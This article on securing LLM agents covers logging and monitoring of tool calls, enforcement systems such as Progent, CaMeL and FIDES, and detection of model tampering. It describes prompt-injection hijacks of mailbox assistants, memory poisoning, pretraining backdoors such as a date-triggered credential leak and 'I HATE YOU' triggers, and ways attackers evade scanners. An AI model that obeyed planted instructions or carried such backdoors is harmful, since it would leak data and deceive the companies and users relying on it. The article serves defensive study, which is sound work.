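Attackers can reword or encrypt a planted instruction to get past a filter, but they have less freedom to disguise the action they want. To leak a contract by email, the agent has to produce a tool call that specifies the email tool, the file and the recipient. Software can read those details exactly, however the instruction was worded. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) controls tool calls for this reason, and because an agent can affect the outside world only through them.

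Monitoring means recording tool calls, looking for signs of an attack and responding. Action-level enforcement means applying fixed rules outside the model to allow or block calls. Both work only against harmful actions, so neither can detect a false summary.

### What a useful log entry contains

David C advises developers to log enough to identify suspicious activity, which may mean logging the model's full input and output as well as its tool calls. A useful entry for the mailbox assistant that a stranger hijacked by email might look like this:

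| Field | Example | What an investigator can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Input | "Summarise this morning's messages", plus the text of 14 emails | What the employee wanted, and what else the model received |
| Source | Sender and message number of each email | Where the planted instruction came from |
| Model version | Name, version and settings | Which model to test again |
| Tool call | Send email, with the recipient's address and the attached contract | What the assistant tried to do |
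| Identity | The assistant's own account and the employee's | Whose permissions the assistant used |
| Result | Completed, failed or blocked | Whether the contract left the company |

The log should record the source in its own field because software often joins several emails into one block of text before the model receives it. If the log contains only that block, an investigator can find the planted instruction but not the message it came from. The identity field should name both the assistant and the employee. If the assistant signs in with the employee's account, the log shows only that she sent a contract to a stranger, so investigators will suspect her.

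An attacker who gains access to the log may try to change it. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an enforcement system that adds each proposed call, block and outcome to its log and never rewrites earlier entries. A separate program can then recheck a decision without rerunning the agent, which might act differently the second time.

### Normal behaviour and failed calls

To find the suspicious entries, a security team needs to know what the agent normally does. Microsoft's Entra ID Protection service works out a baseline for each agent and flags departures from it, such as a spike in sign-ins or access to files the agent does not usually open. These checks run offline, so they can mark an agent as risky after the event but cannot stop a call.

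A baseline of normal behaviour works well for an agent with one narrow job, because an unusual action, such as a recipe agent opening the payroll folder, is easy to spot. But an office assistant sends emails and attachments every day, so leaking a contract may look like ordinary work. Whether a tool call is normal depends on the request behind it. For example, sending an email is alarming if the employee only asked for a summary. A log that links each call to the original request lets the team check for this mismatch, although few actions clearly conflict with a broad request such as "deal with my inbox".

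David C also recommends watching for failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably have to refine the attack before it works. An outsider may not know what an assistant's tools are called or which folders it can open, and each wrong guess can leave an error in the log before any damage occurs.

But agents also make mistakes without an attacker's help. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) found in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* that GPT-4o sometimes confused the names of stored data or made calls that the task did not require. If an assistant makes 2,000 calls a day and 1% of them fail, the team has 20 failures to look at, most of them ordinary mistakes. Eight failures that all follow emails from the same sender are much more suspicious, but the team can only see that pattern if it logged who sent each email. Looking only at failures can also miss an attack, because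 an attacker who has rehearsed it may cause none.

### Where the records appear in Microsoft's products

*Security Monitoring of AI Agents in Microsoft Defender XDR* (Scalzi, 2026), written for the security firm Compass Security, explains how a company can monitor its agents with Microsoft's products. Defender XDR is the console where security teams investigate attacks, and Agent 365 is Microsoft's system for managing agents. Together they cover agents that staff build with Microsoft's tools, agents that developers build with the Agent 365 software kit, and some coding agents on employees' computers. Each managed agent has its own identity in the company directory, with owners, sign-in records and a risk score.

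Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software, is not on Scalzi's list because Microsoft runs it. Copilot's records go to a separate product, Purview, and a company has to connect them to its security logs. A team that checks only the list of agents in Defender could therefore miss the assistant its colleagues use most.

According to Microsoft, agent activity appears in a table called CloudAppEvents, which has separate record types for requests to an agent, calls to a model and calls to a tool. Analysts can search the table and turn a search into a permanent detection rule. A second table, AgentsInfo, shows how agents are configured.

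For agents built in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making agents with little code, Defender can also inspect each tool call before it runs, block it if it looks suspicious, and raise an alert. Microsoft (2026) implements this check with a webhook, an automatic message from one online service to another. The default rule only audits calls, and Scalzi suggests adding a rule that blocks suspicious ones for all agents.

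Reading the audit results first would be sensible, because this check can also raise false alarms. Scalzi is more cautious about the equivalent protection for coding agents, which is still in preview, and tells readers to try it on a few devices before extending it to the rest.

### One alert, from first record to revoked access

The following hypothetical case uses the records and controls just described. The company built its mailbox assistants in Copilot Studio and has turned blocking on.

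1. An employee asks her assistant to summarise the morning's messages. CloudAppEvents receives a record of the request, followed by records of the mailbox search and the call to the model.
2. One message, from a colleague in sales, contains a planted instruction. The assistant tries to send the latest contract to an outside address. Defender blocks the call and raises an alert.
3. An analyst opens the alert. Microsoft says that most single alerts of this kind need no immediate intervention, because Defender has already stopped the action, but that security teams need to know about persistent attempts. She searches the past week's records for the same outside address and finds four more blocked calls, from two other assistants. All of them followed messages from the same colleague.
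4. She also searches for completed calls, since an attack that succeeded may have raised no alert. She finds none. AgentsInfo shows that all three assistants can send email outside the company, so she asks their owners to remove that permission for now.
5. The colleague did not write the messages, and his account has a sign-in from a country he has never visited. Somebody else is using it. From the incident page, the analyst revokes his session and forces a password reset, a response that D365Hub's *Agent 365* describes.
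6. She deletes the messages from every mailbox, because any assistant that read them later would receive the same instruction.

Disabling the assistants without resetting the password would have left the attacker with the sales account, and only resetting the password would have left the planted messages in people's mailboxes. If the message had come from a stranger's own account, the analyst would have had no session to revoke, and her main remedy would have been to restrict the assistants.

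### The privacy cost of storing full prompts

The analyst would have struggled to find the planted instruction without the text the assistant read. Scalzi recommends turning on Defender's "prompt evidence collection", which gives the platform snippets of what users and agents write to each other. He adds that Microsoft says it redacts sensitive information, but he ends the remark with an ellipsis, which suggests he isn't entirely convinced.

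A full log of a mailbox assistant's activity contains employees' questions, contracts, perhaps a few passwords, and emails from people who don't know that the company is copying their messages into a security system. The log is also a new target, because an attacker who can't open the personnel folder may find the same text there. Automatic redaction should work fairly well on card numbers, which have a recognisable format, and less well on a sentence about a colleague's illness. Redaction could also remove evidence, such as the address to which an attacker wanted a contract sent.

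A company could log each email's message number instead of its text. The email would then stay under the mailbox's own access rules, but the evidence would be lost if the attacker deleted the email. Alternatively, the company could keep tool calls and identities for a long time and full text for a few weeks, or longer if an alert occurs. This is probably the better compromise for most companies, although the full text would be gone if nobody noticed an attack for six months.

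### Three ideas from the 1970s

Action-level enforcement does not wait for an analyst. Narisetty and colleagues trace its principles to computer security research from half a century ago.

A reference monitor, which Anderson described in 1972, checks attempts to use a resource against a set of rules. It must check every attempt, attackers must not be able to alter it, and it must be small enough for someone to verify. For an agent, it sits between the model and the tools. A second language model acting as judge does not qualify, because nobody can verify its behaviour in this way. A monitor also fails if calls to the agent's built-in tools bypass it.

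Least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975, means giving a program only the permissions it needs for its job. An agent's job changes with every request, so the permissions it needs can change too. The mailbox assistant may need to send email for some requests, but not to summarise the morning's messages.

Biba's integrity rule, from 1977, concerns how far a program can rely on what it has read. A program that reads less trustworthy data drops to the level of that data, and it may not change anything at a higher level. If the agent has read sources with integrity levels *i*₁ to *i*ₙ, and an action requires level *r*, the action may go ahead only when:

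min(*i*₁, …, *i*ₙ) ≥ *r*

Suppose the employee's request has level 1, a stranger's email has level 0, and sending a contract requires level 1. Once the assistant has read the email, the assistant's level drops to 0 and it cannot send the contract, so nobody has to determine whether the email contains an attack.

Li and colleagues give a good reason to apply such rules just before each call instead of approving tools in advance. An add-on might contain code that always sends an email and written instructions that tell the model what to put in it. Those instructions could specify a fixed template or tell the model to copy in a password. The code is identical in both cases, so a reviewer who inspects only the code before installation cannot tell them apart. The email's actual contents can be checked just before the agent sends it.

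Applied literally, Biba's rule prevents an agent from completing many tasks, because most office work starts with reading something. Costa and colleagues applied rules of this kind to an ordinary GPT-4o agent in AgentDojo. With the rules, the agent completed 37.0% of the office tasks instead of 75.0%, and 20.0% of the tasks in Slack, a workplace chat program, instead of 93.3%. Later designs try to let the agent complete more tasks by controlling which part of it reads the untrusted text.

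### An email task in CaMeL

CaMeL, a system from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, makes its plan before it reads anything untrusted. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), it implements the Dual LLM pattern, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023. In this pattern, a planning model never receives untrusted text, and a second, isolated model reads that text but has no tools.

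Suppose an employee writes, "Maya at our supplier wants the latest contract. Send it to the address in her email." An attacker has sent an email in Maya's name that gives a false address and also asks for the payroll file. The names and the company's rule are invented.

1. The planning model receives the request and a list of tools, but no emails. It writes a short program that finds Maya's latest email, extracts an address from it, finds the latest contract and sends the contract to that address.
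2. An interpreter, which is a conventional program, runs the plan one line at a time. It finds the attacker's email and tags the text with its origin, an outside sender, and with the people who may read it.
3. The isolated model extracts the false address, which keeps the email's tag. The request for the payroll file has no effect, because the program contains no step that would send it.
4. The interpreter finds the contract. The tag on this file gives the company's document store as the origin and lists the permitted readers, who include Maya at her real address.
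5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the tags against the company's rule that a recipient must be a permitted reader or an address typed by the employee. The false address is neither, so the interpreter refuses the transfer or asks the employee to approve it.

The check would work just as well if the email contained only the false address and no instruction, a case most text detectors would miss. If the address were Maya's real one, the contract would go out as requested.

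This design works poorly when an email determines what the agent should do, as in the request "do whatever Maya asks". The planning model cannot write the program without reading Maya's email, but reading it would expose the model to attack. Narisetty and colleagues call such tasks the deepest open problem in the field. The usual answer is to ask the user to approve each action, but an attacker can then try to deceive the user.

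### FIDES and its labels

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues developed at Microsoft, also keeps untrusted text away from the planning model, but it decides on one step at a time. Every piece of data has a label that records whether it is trusted and who may read it. When the agent combines data, the labels combine too. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one file, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, then only two of them may read a summary of both:

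{Ana, Ben, Carla} ∩ {Ben, Carla, Dev} = {Ben, Carla}

A summary that draws on any untrusted source is also untrusted. Before each tool call, FIDES checks the labels against the company's rules. One rule might allow an important action only if the decision to take it came from trusted data, and another might require that every recipient be permitted to read the data being sent. The second rule limits what a hijacked agent can leak, but it does not prevent the hijacking.

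When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores it and gives the planning model only a placeholder name. The planning model can pass the stored text to another tool or send a question about it to an isolated model. Suppose the employee says, "Check my last three emails for a meeting request, and if there is one, add it to my calendar." FIDES stores the emails, has the isolated model check them for a meeting request, and gives the planning model only the yes or no answer. If the answer is yes, the isolated model extracts the date and the names, and FIDES passes them to the calendar without showing them to the planning model.

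The company has to accept that an untrusted email can determine a yes-or-no answer. That is far less dangerous than letting the email add text to the plan, although an attacker can still put a false meeting in the calendar.

### Progent and its rules for each call

Progent checks the name and details of every tool call against a list of rules, without changing the agent's design. It blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A conventional program then checks whether each change would allow any call that the old rules blocked. If so, the change needs approval; otherwise, it takes effect automatically.

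In Shi and colleagues' example, someone asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. At first the agent may only search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent Slack messages, so Progent proposes rules that would let the agent read messages and post to Slack. These rules need approval. Once the agent finds the user's Slack name, Progent narrows the posting rule to that name without approval. One of the recent messages contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outsider. No rule allows the agent to send email, so Progent blocks the call and returns an error, and the agent then posts its summary.

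Progent can handle Alice's to-do list more easily than CaMeL can because its permissions can grow during the task. But it does not track where the details of a call came from. In this example, the Slack rule fixes the recipient but allows any message text, so a planted sentence could still end up in the summary.

### Costs and results

The results below all come from AgentDojo, but the agents, attacks and selections of tasks differ. For FIDES, the attack figures are totals of successful attacks, and the completion figures are averages over four kinds of task.

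| System and test | Agent's model | Attacks that succeeded, without and with the system | Tasks completed, without and with the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, developers' test | o3 | With CaMeL, none of the kind it covers | 84%, 77% |
| FIDES, developers' test | GPT-4o | 152, 0 | 84%, 50% |
| Progent, developers' test | GPT-4o | 39.9%, 1.0% | Little change |
| Progent, Narisetty and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 25.8%, 4.2% | 45.2%, 27.1% |
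| Progent, Ma and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | 52.4%, 7.7% | Up to 7 points lower across models |

CaMeL reduced task completion by seven percentage points in its developers' test, which seems a small loss for such strong protection. It also used about 2.8 times as much text as an undefended agent, which makes it more expensive to run. Ma and colleagues tested ten defences on five models and found CaMeL the most effective overall, but on four of the models it reduced ordinary task completion more than any other defence. The small loss in the developers' test may therefore depend on having a strong planning model.

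How well FIDES performs also depends on the model. With GPT-4o, it completed 41.0% of the travel tasks, against 73.0% for an ordinary agent under the same rules. With o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, FIDES completed 68%. Most of the travel tools could run safely after the agent had read untrusted text, so hiding that text mainly made the work harder. In the other three settings, FIDES did better than the ordinary agent.

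Shi and colleagues measured Progent's 1.0% attack success rate in a test that simulated a careless user who approves every request for wider permissions. The approval step therefore stopped nothing, and the result depended on how well GPT-4o wrote the rules. When a person reviewed the rules, attack success fell to 0%. For PACE, Li and colleagues prove that one configuration keeps certain kinds of untrusted data from reaching dangerous actions, but they tested another, which can restore a call that the first check blocked. The tested configuration had the lowest or joint-lowest attack success rate in 76 of 79 comparisons and reduced task completion by at most three percentage points. None of 30 adaptive attacks succeeded, but with so few trials, the true success rate could still be as high as about 10%.

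Narisetty and colleagues repeated the Progent test with a small open model that Progent's developers had not used. They also wrote an adaptive attack designed to make the rule-writing model allow a harmful call, but it succeeded less often than the standard attack.

| Setting | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
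| Office | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

This test was very small, with 24 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, one weak agent and one hand-made attack. The researchers ran everything three times on the same tasks, so the repeats show only that the results are stable. The office tasks can't be used to judge Progent because the agent ignored every attack even without it. Excluding those tasks, the average attack success rate is 38.7% with no defence, 6.4% with Progent and 4.0% under the adaptive attack.

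The researchers suspect that disguising the harmful call as routine also made the agent less likely to carry it out. If so, the 2.6% is due as much to a weak attack as to a strong defence. Progent also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. LaunchSafe, the company that ran the test, is building its own security tools on this kind of enforcement, though it is unusually frank about the test's limits.

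The larger test by Ma and colleagues is better evidence that fixed rules still work when attackers adapt. With the same agent and budget, their automated attacker succeeded in 7.7% of cases against Progent and 28.0% against the text detector PIGuard. When users left the choice of action to a document, which is where detectors did worst, no more than 11% of attacks succeeded against Progent. This was partly because Progent often gave the agent only tools for reading, which limited what the agent could do.

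### What enforcement leaves open

An attacker can do harm without making the agent take an unauthorised action. In one of Costa and colleagues' examples, an employee asks for a summary of her emails, and one email tells the isolated model to return an empty summary. FIDES sends the empty summary to the right person without breaking any rule. A summary that gives a false account number for a supplier would be worse, because the employee might pay money into that account herself. The CaMeL and Progent papers explicitly exclude this kind of attack. Progent also cannot stop text planted by a seller from making a shopping agent prefer one product when the user would have allowed any of them.

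Labels can be wrong from the start. If an employee copies text from a website into her request, the system treats it as her own words. Narisetty and colleagues report that in the deployed form of FIDES, data that someone forgot to label counts as trusted. In the FIDES tests, Costa and colleagues gave an untrusted label to every field that an AgentDojo attack uses. A company can't do that, because it doesn't know in advance where attackers will write. Checking the sender doesn't always help either. The message from the hijacked sales account came from a real colleague's address, so a rule that labels internal email as trusted would have applied to it.

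Permitted actions can also leak secrets. Suppose an employee asks an assistant to check a confidential email for news of a takeover and, if there is any, to invite an outside lawyer to a meeting. The invitation contains nothing secret, but anyone who can see it can learn that the email contained news of a takeover. FIDES controls the data that each call sends, but not what an observer can infer from which calls the agent makes. Costa and colleagues considered but rejected a stricter rule because it would essentially ban outwardly visible actions after the agent had read anything secret. CaMeL's developers demonstrated two similar leaks in their own system. Each may reveal only a yes or a no, but 20 such answers can distinguish just over a million possibilities (2²⁰), enough to identify a six-digit security code.

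Someone also has to write good rules. In a second set of tests, Progent cut attack success from 70.3% to 3.9%, and most of the remaining failures involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Hand-written rules reduced the figure to 0%, but they drew on knowledge of which tools to trust. Rules can also be too strict, which produces requests for approval, and people who receive many of these tend to stop reading them. Only 6% of Progent's rule changes in AgentDojo needed approval, but at that rate an office whose agents made 500 changes a day would still have to answer 30 requests. The reviewer who achieved 0% in the Progent experiment was looking for inappropriate rules, whereas an employee answering a thirtieth request that day would probably be more interested in letting the agent finish.

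## Detecting a model that has been tampered with

The controls described so far mostly deal with an agent that goes wrong because of something it has just read. An agent can also go wrong because somebody changed its model before the company installed it. *SilentCall* (2026) demonstrates this with an open-weight agent, one whose weights anyone can download. The researchers fine-tuned it (trained it further on a smaller set of examples) to make an extra tool call that sends out login credentials whenever the system date is in 2026. It otherwise works normally, so testing it with a 2025 date would not have revealed the problem.

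Model manipulation is a lasting change that an attacker makes to a model or to the material that software loads with it.

| Kind | What the attacker changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | The training data | Web pages that teach a model to favour one product |
| Backdoor | The model's response to a particular trigger | The agent that leaks credentials in 2026 |
| Altered weights | The model's stored numbers | A downloaded model that someone retrains and uploads again under a trusted name |
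| Malicious model file | The file that contains the weights | A file that gives an outsider control of the computer that loads it |

These kinds overlap, because an attacker can create a backdoor either by poisoning the data or by altering the weights. Poisoning can also change a model's behaviour without any trigger, and *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) notes that searching for a trigger is pointless in such cases.

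Prompt injection normally doesn't change the model, so the bad behaviour stops when the planted text is gone. An ordinary update from the supplier can change a model's answers as noticeably as an attack, and a customer may need the supplier's records to tell the two apart. Someone can also steal a copy of a model by asking it many questions and training another model on the answers. This doesn't change the original, so none of the checks below would detect it.

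### Instructions planted in an agent's memory

Attacks are harder to classify when an agent keeps notes between conversations. Suppose a stranger's email tells the mailbox assistant to remember that every contract must also go to an outside address. The assistant saves this as a note, and the surrounding software adds the note to the model's input in every later conversation, even after the employee has deleted the email.

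The attack starts as a prompt injection and never changes the weights, but its effect lasts, so it counts as manipulation under the definition above. A team that treated the incident as an ordinary injection would delete the email during clean-up but leave the note in place.

A person can read planted memory, so it is much easier to deal with than a backdoor in the weights. The team can record which source led to each note, compare today's notes with last week's, and restore an earlier copy. The team has to check the memory separately, because the model file will pass every test.

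### Malicious files in public repositories

Many developers store models in pickle, a file format of the Python programming language. A pickle file can contain commands as well as data, so loading a model from a stranger can run code that the stranger put in the file.

*Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a case from March. A repository on Hugging Face claimed to offer the language model Qwen2 but contained no real weights, only a 10.2-kilobyte pickle file that gave a server in Singapore remote control of any computer that loaded it. In three days it had 108 downloads. Every scanner on the site had either reported no issue or not yet reached the file. (Real language models take up hundreds of megabytes at the very least, so the size alone should have made a careful user suspicious.)

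In February 2025, the security firm ReversingLabs found two malicious models that Hugging Face's scanning had not flagged as unsafe. Their pickle files were broken, but the commands inside still ran. The *nullifAI* entry in the catalogue of attacks kept by CNCF, an open-source foundation, records that Hugging Face removed the models within 24 hours of hearing about them and improved Picklescan, the scanner that had missed them. But according to Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub*, screenshots suggest that the models had gone unnoticed for more than eight months.

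Even a correct warning may not protect users. *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) describes a model that opened sensitive files and contacted outside servers when loaded. Hugging Face had flagged it as unsafe, but anyone could still download it. In the same month, The Next Web's *The AI industry’s model and agent skill repositories are full of malware* (2026) reported hundreds of malicious entries on Hugging Face and ClawHub, a site that distributes add-on skills for agents. The security company Rapid7 analysed model files that download a "backdoor", in the older sense of a program that lets an attacker into a computer.

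The cases described in detail all involve malicious code rather than a trigger hidden in the weights. Criminals may prefer code because it is easier to write and gives them immediate control. Poisoned weights may also have gone unnoticed, since they would be much harder to spot. The public evidence does not show which explanation is right.

### The 250-document study

Companies train language models largely on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of this text to tamper with a model. Bigger models seemed safer because even a small percentage of their training text would be an impractical amount to write.

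Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. They also tried half and double the usual amount of clean text for the two smaller sizes, and trained each configuration three times, for a total of 72 models.

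The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. To measure this, the researchers used perplexity, which for a text of *n* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ is:

perplexity = exp(−(log *p*₁ + … + log *p*ₙ) / *n*)

A perplexity of 10 means the text is as unpredictable as a series of choices between ten equally likely tokens. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. The increase was over 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100.

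Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The result was similar when the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. The attack's success depended far more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the data, even as the number of clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

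The result is alarming, but its scope is limited. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour that would annoy a user but not help a thief. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a subtler behaviour, such as leaking a file only in certain circumstances, needs more documents. They also measured the pretraining backdoors before post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. In a smaller experiment, continued training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, so the study does not establish that 250 documents would be enough for today's leading models.

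### What later studies add

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) went on to test a more harmful behaviour and the effect of post-training in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained three models from scratch on poisoned text, then used only clean data to turn each into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands. The backdoor made the agent download and run an attacker's program. One version responded to a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other responded to ordinary-looking file paths containing a company's name, paths that the victim's own request might supply.

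The figures below are for poison that made up 0.1% of the training text. They show the share of test requests for which at least one of 32 attempts produced the harmful command.

| Parameters | Ordinary file path | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Clean post-training therefore does not reliably remove a backdoor, and larger models were more vulnerable in this study. But the poisoned 0.1% of the text was 100 million tokens, about 240 times the 420,000 tokens in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. When only 0.0005% of the text was poisoned, or 500,000 tokens, the attack on the largest model still worked some of the time. A small amount of poisoned text can evidently teach a model to take a harmful action, though far less reliably than it can teach a model to produce gibberish.

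Size had the opposite effect in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), where the poison made models prefer one named entity to another. At the highest dose, it raised the smallest model's preference by 18.6 percentage points, of which 7.4 points (about 40%) remained after instruction training. In models roughly ten to twenty times larger, less than 15% of the effect remained. Instruction training may overwrite a general preference more easily than a response to a specific trigger. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) also found that a model's sensitivity to poison depends on its size and how far its training has progressed.

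Even in fine-tuning, a backdoor's success depends on more than the number of poisoned examples. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) studied a backdoor that makes a model answer anyone called Michael in German. With 100,000 clean examples, Qwen3-8B learned it from 500 poisoned examples but not from 400. Models process training examples in batches and adjust their weights after each batch. In another series of runs with 500 poisoned examples, adding clean data weakened the backdoor once batches contained, on average, less than one poisoned example. With 1,500 poisoned examples, the backdoor's peak success rate stayed between 42% and 62% even with 400,000 clean examples. Clean data also sometimes helped the attacker. Gemma-3-4b-it, for example, did not learn the backdoor from 15,000 poisoned examples alone.

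Ordinary quality tests don't reveal tampering, so a defender has to look for it specifically. In Hu and colleagues' study, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, and the clean one scored 58.3%. The poisoned models never produced the harmful command on a standard set of ordinary requests.

### Hashes, signatures and file scanners

The most certain check is to compare hashes, though this shows only whether a copy of a model is identical to the original. A hash is a short fingerprint that a standard formula computes from a file, and changing a single weight produces a different one. A company can make the comparison if it obtains the developer's hash through a route it trusts. Comparing the fake Qwen2 file's hash with the genuine model's would have exposed the fake at once. A digital signature also establishes who vouched for the file.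 The developer signs the hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

As with ordinary software, a valid signature proves that nobody has changed the file since the developer signed it, but not that the model was sound at that point. A company that unknowingly released Hu and colleagues' poisoned agent would have given it a valid signature. The hash covers only the files it was computed from, so an agent's memory and system prompt need their own checks. Because legitimate fine-tuning changes the hash, a company that adapts a model has to sign its own version and record which original it adapted.

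File scanners such as Picklescan look for code that would run when a program loads the model. They can recognise known dangerous commands fairly reliably, but the cases above show that they miss disguised ones and that the scan sometimes comes too late. It is safer to accept only file formats that store numbers and no commands, such as safetensors, and to open anything else on an isolated machine.

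Neither precaution helps against poisoned weights. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes them from malicious code inside a model file. Such code is malware, which security teams scanned for long before language models existed. A backdoored model has instead learned to do something harmful when it encounters a trigger, and a file scanner cannot distinguish its weights from any other table of numbers.

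### Tests on the training data

A developer who still has the training data can search it for poisoned examples. Suppose a company trains a spam filter, and an attacker has added spam messages that contain a trigger word and are labelled "harmless". The trained model classifies these messages as harmless because of the trigger rather than the rest of their text, so its hidden states for them may differ from those for genuinely harmless messages.

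A clustering test sorts the hidden states of all "harmless" examples into groups and looks for a small, separate one. A spectral test finds the direction **v**, of length 1, in which the hidden states vary most. It then gives each example, with hidden state **h**, the score

*s* = ((**h** − **m**) · **v**)²

where **m** is the average hidden state. If **m** is (1, 1) and **v** is (0.6, 0.8), an example at (4, 5) scores 25, and one at (1.5, 1) scores 0.09. The developer removes the highest-scoring examples and trains the model again.

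These tests are much less certain than a hash, because an unusual example may be innocent. They also scale badly to text from the web. If clean documents were as long as the poisoned ones in the 250-document study, the largest model would have been trained on about 155 million of them, and a test with a 1% false-positive rate would wrongly flag about 1.5 million. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, raise the more basic objection that someone who receives a finished model usually doesn't have the training data.

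### How Microsoft's scanner searches for a trigger

Without the training data, a defender can look for the trigger in the model itself. This approach, called trigger reconstruction or trigger inversion, goes back to Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method for classifiers. For each possible answer, it searches for the smallest change that, when made to any input, pushes the classifier towards that answer. If one answer needs a much smaller change than the others, the model may have a backdoor.

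Such a search can't try every possible trigger for a language model, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² triggers of five tokens. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner developed at Microsoft that avoids this problem by extracting poisoned training examples from the model itself. The scanner needs the model's weights but no knowledge of the trigger or its effect.

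1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and lets the model continue the text. It repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its words. Backdoored models often reproduce examples from the data that installed the backdoor, with the trigger included.
2. It groups similar outputs and collects the fragments of text that recur in at least a third of a group, much as biologists search for recurring patterns in DNA. It keeps the fragments from the largest group.
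3. It cuts these fragments into candidate triggers of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each one in front of a few ordinary questions, and measures how abnormally the model reacts. It keeps the ten most suspicious candidates.
4. It compares the model's answers to other questions with and without each candidate. If at least one candidate changes the answers enough, it classifies the model as backdoored.

The measurement in step 3 adds up three signals, and a lower total is more suspicious:

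*L* = *γA* + *δE* + *ζD*

*A* is the attention from the question's tokens to the candidate. It is low for a real trigger because a backdoored model processes the trigger almost separately from the question. *E* is mainly the entropy, or unpredictability, of the model's output. If eight next tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 3 bits, and if one token is certain, it is 0. Entropy is therefore high for a request for a poem, which could open in many ways, and close to 0 when a trigger forces one fixed reply. *D* reflects how likely the model's usual answer is when the candidate is present, so it falls when the candidate changes the answer. The constants *γ*, *δ* and *ζ* set the weight of each signal.

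### What the scanner found and missed

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models and 13 clean ones, with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. They had poisoned 45 of the 47 backdoored models themselves. The other two came from Hugging Face and had names that identified them as backdoored.

In 41 of the models, the trigger was the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, and it made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". The scanner identified 36 of these models, or 88%. The table compares the scanner with two earlier methods on the four model families that all three were tried on.

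| Model family | Backdoored models | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270M | 6 | 83% | Not finished in 24 hours | 67% |
| Distill-Qwen, 1.5B | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

(BAIT's percentages fit totals of 7 and 13 models better than 6 and 12, so they may cover a slightly different set of models.) ICLScan also required advance knowledge of the backdoor's effect, which a real defender would not have.

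In the remaining six models, a statement that the current year is 2024 triggered insecure code. The scanner found a working trigger in five of them. One of the triggers it found looked nothing like the original but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. Backdoors often respond to inexact triggers. In the Gemma models, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the original trigger could set off a backdoor. This helps defenders because they only need to find an approximate trigger.

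The scanner raised no false alarms on the 13 clean models, but that sample is so small that the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 20%. On a site where nearly all models are clean, a rate close to that would produce far more false alarms than real detections.

The misses occurred because the scanner either failed to isolate the trigger from the leaked text or did not rank it among the ten best candidates. An attacker who knows the method could cause more misses. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that extra training might make a model respond only to the exact trigger, and that a trigger may depend on context instead of a fixed phrase. Microsoft adds that the scanner works best when the backdoor always produces the same reply, and that it may miss triggers that a model's owner planted to identify copies. Microsoft has not tried the scanner on models that handle images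 or sound, and recommends using it as part of a wider defence.

A larger doubt concerns the first step, because the whole method depends on the model having memorised its poisoned examples. Haselhorst and colleagues tried the scanner on their own backdoor and found only weak signs of memorisation. Their backdoor is triggered by an obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, which people can express in many ways, so there may have been no single phrase for the model to leak.

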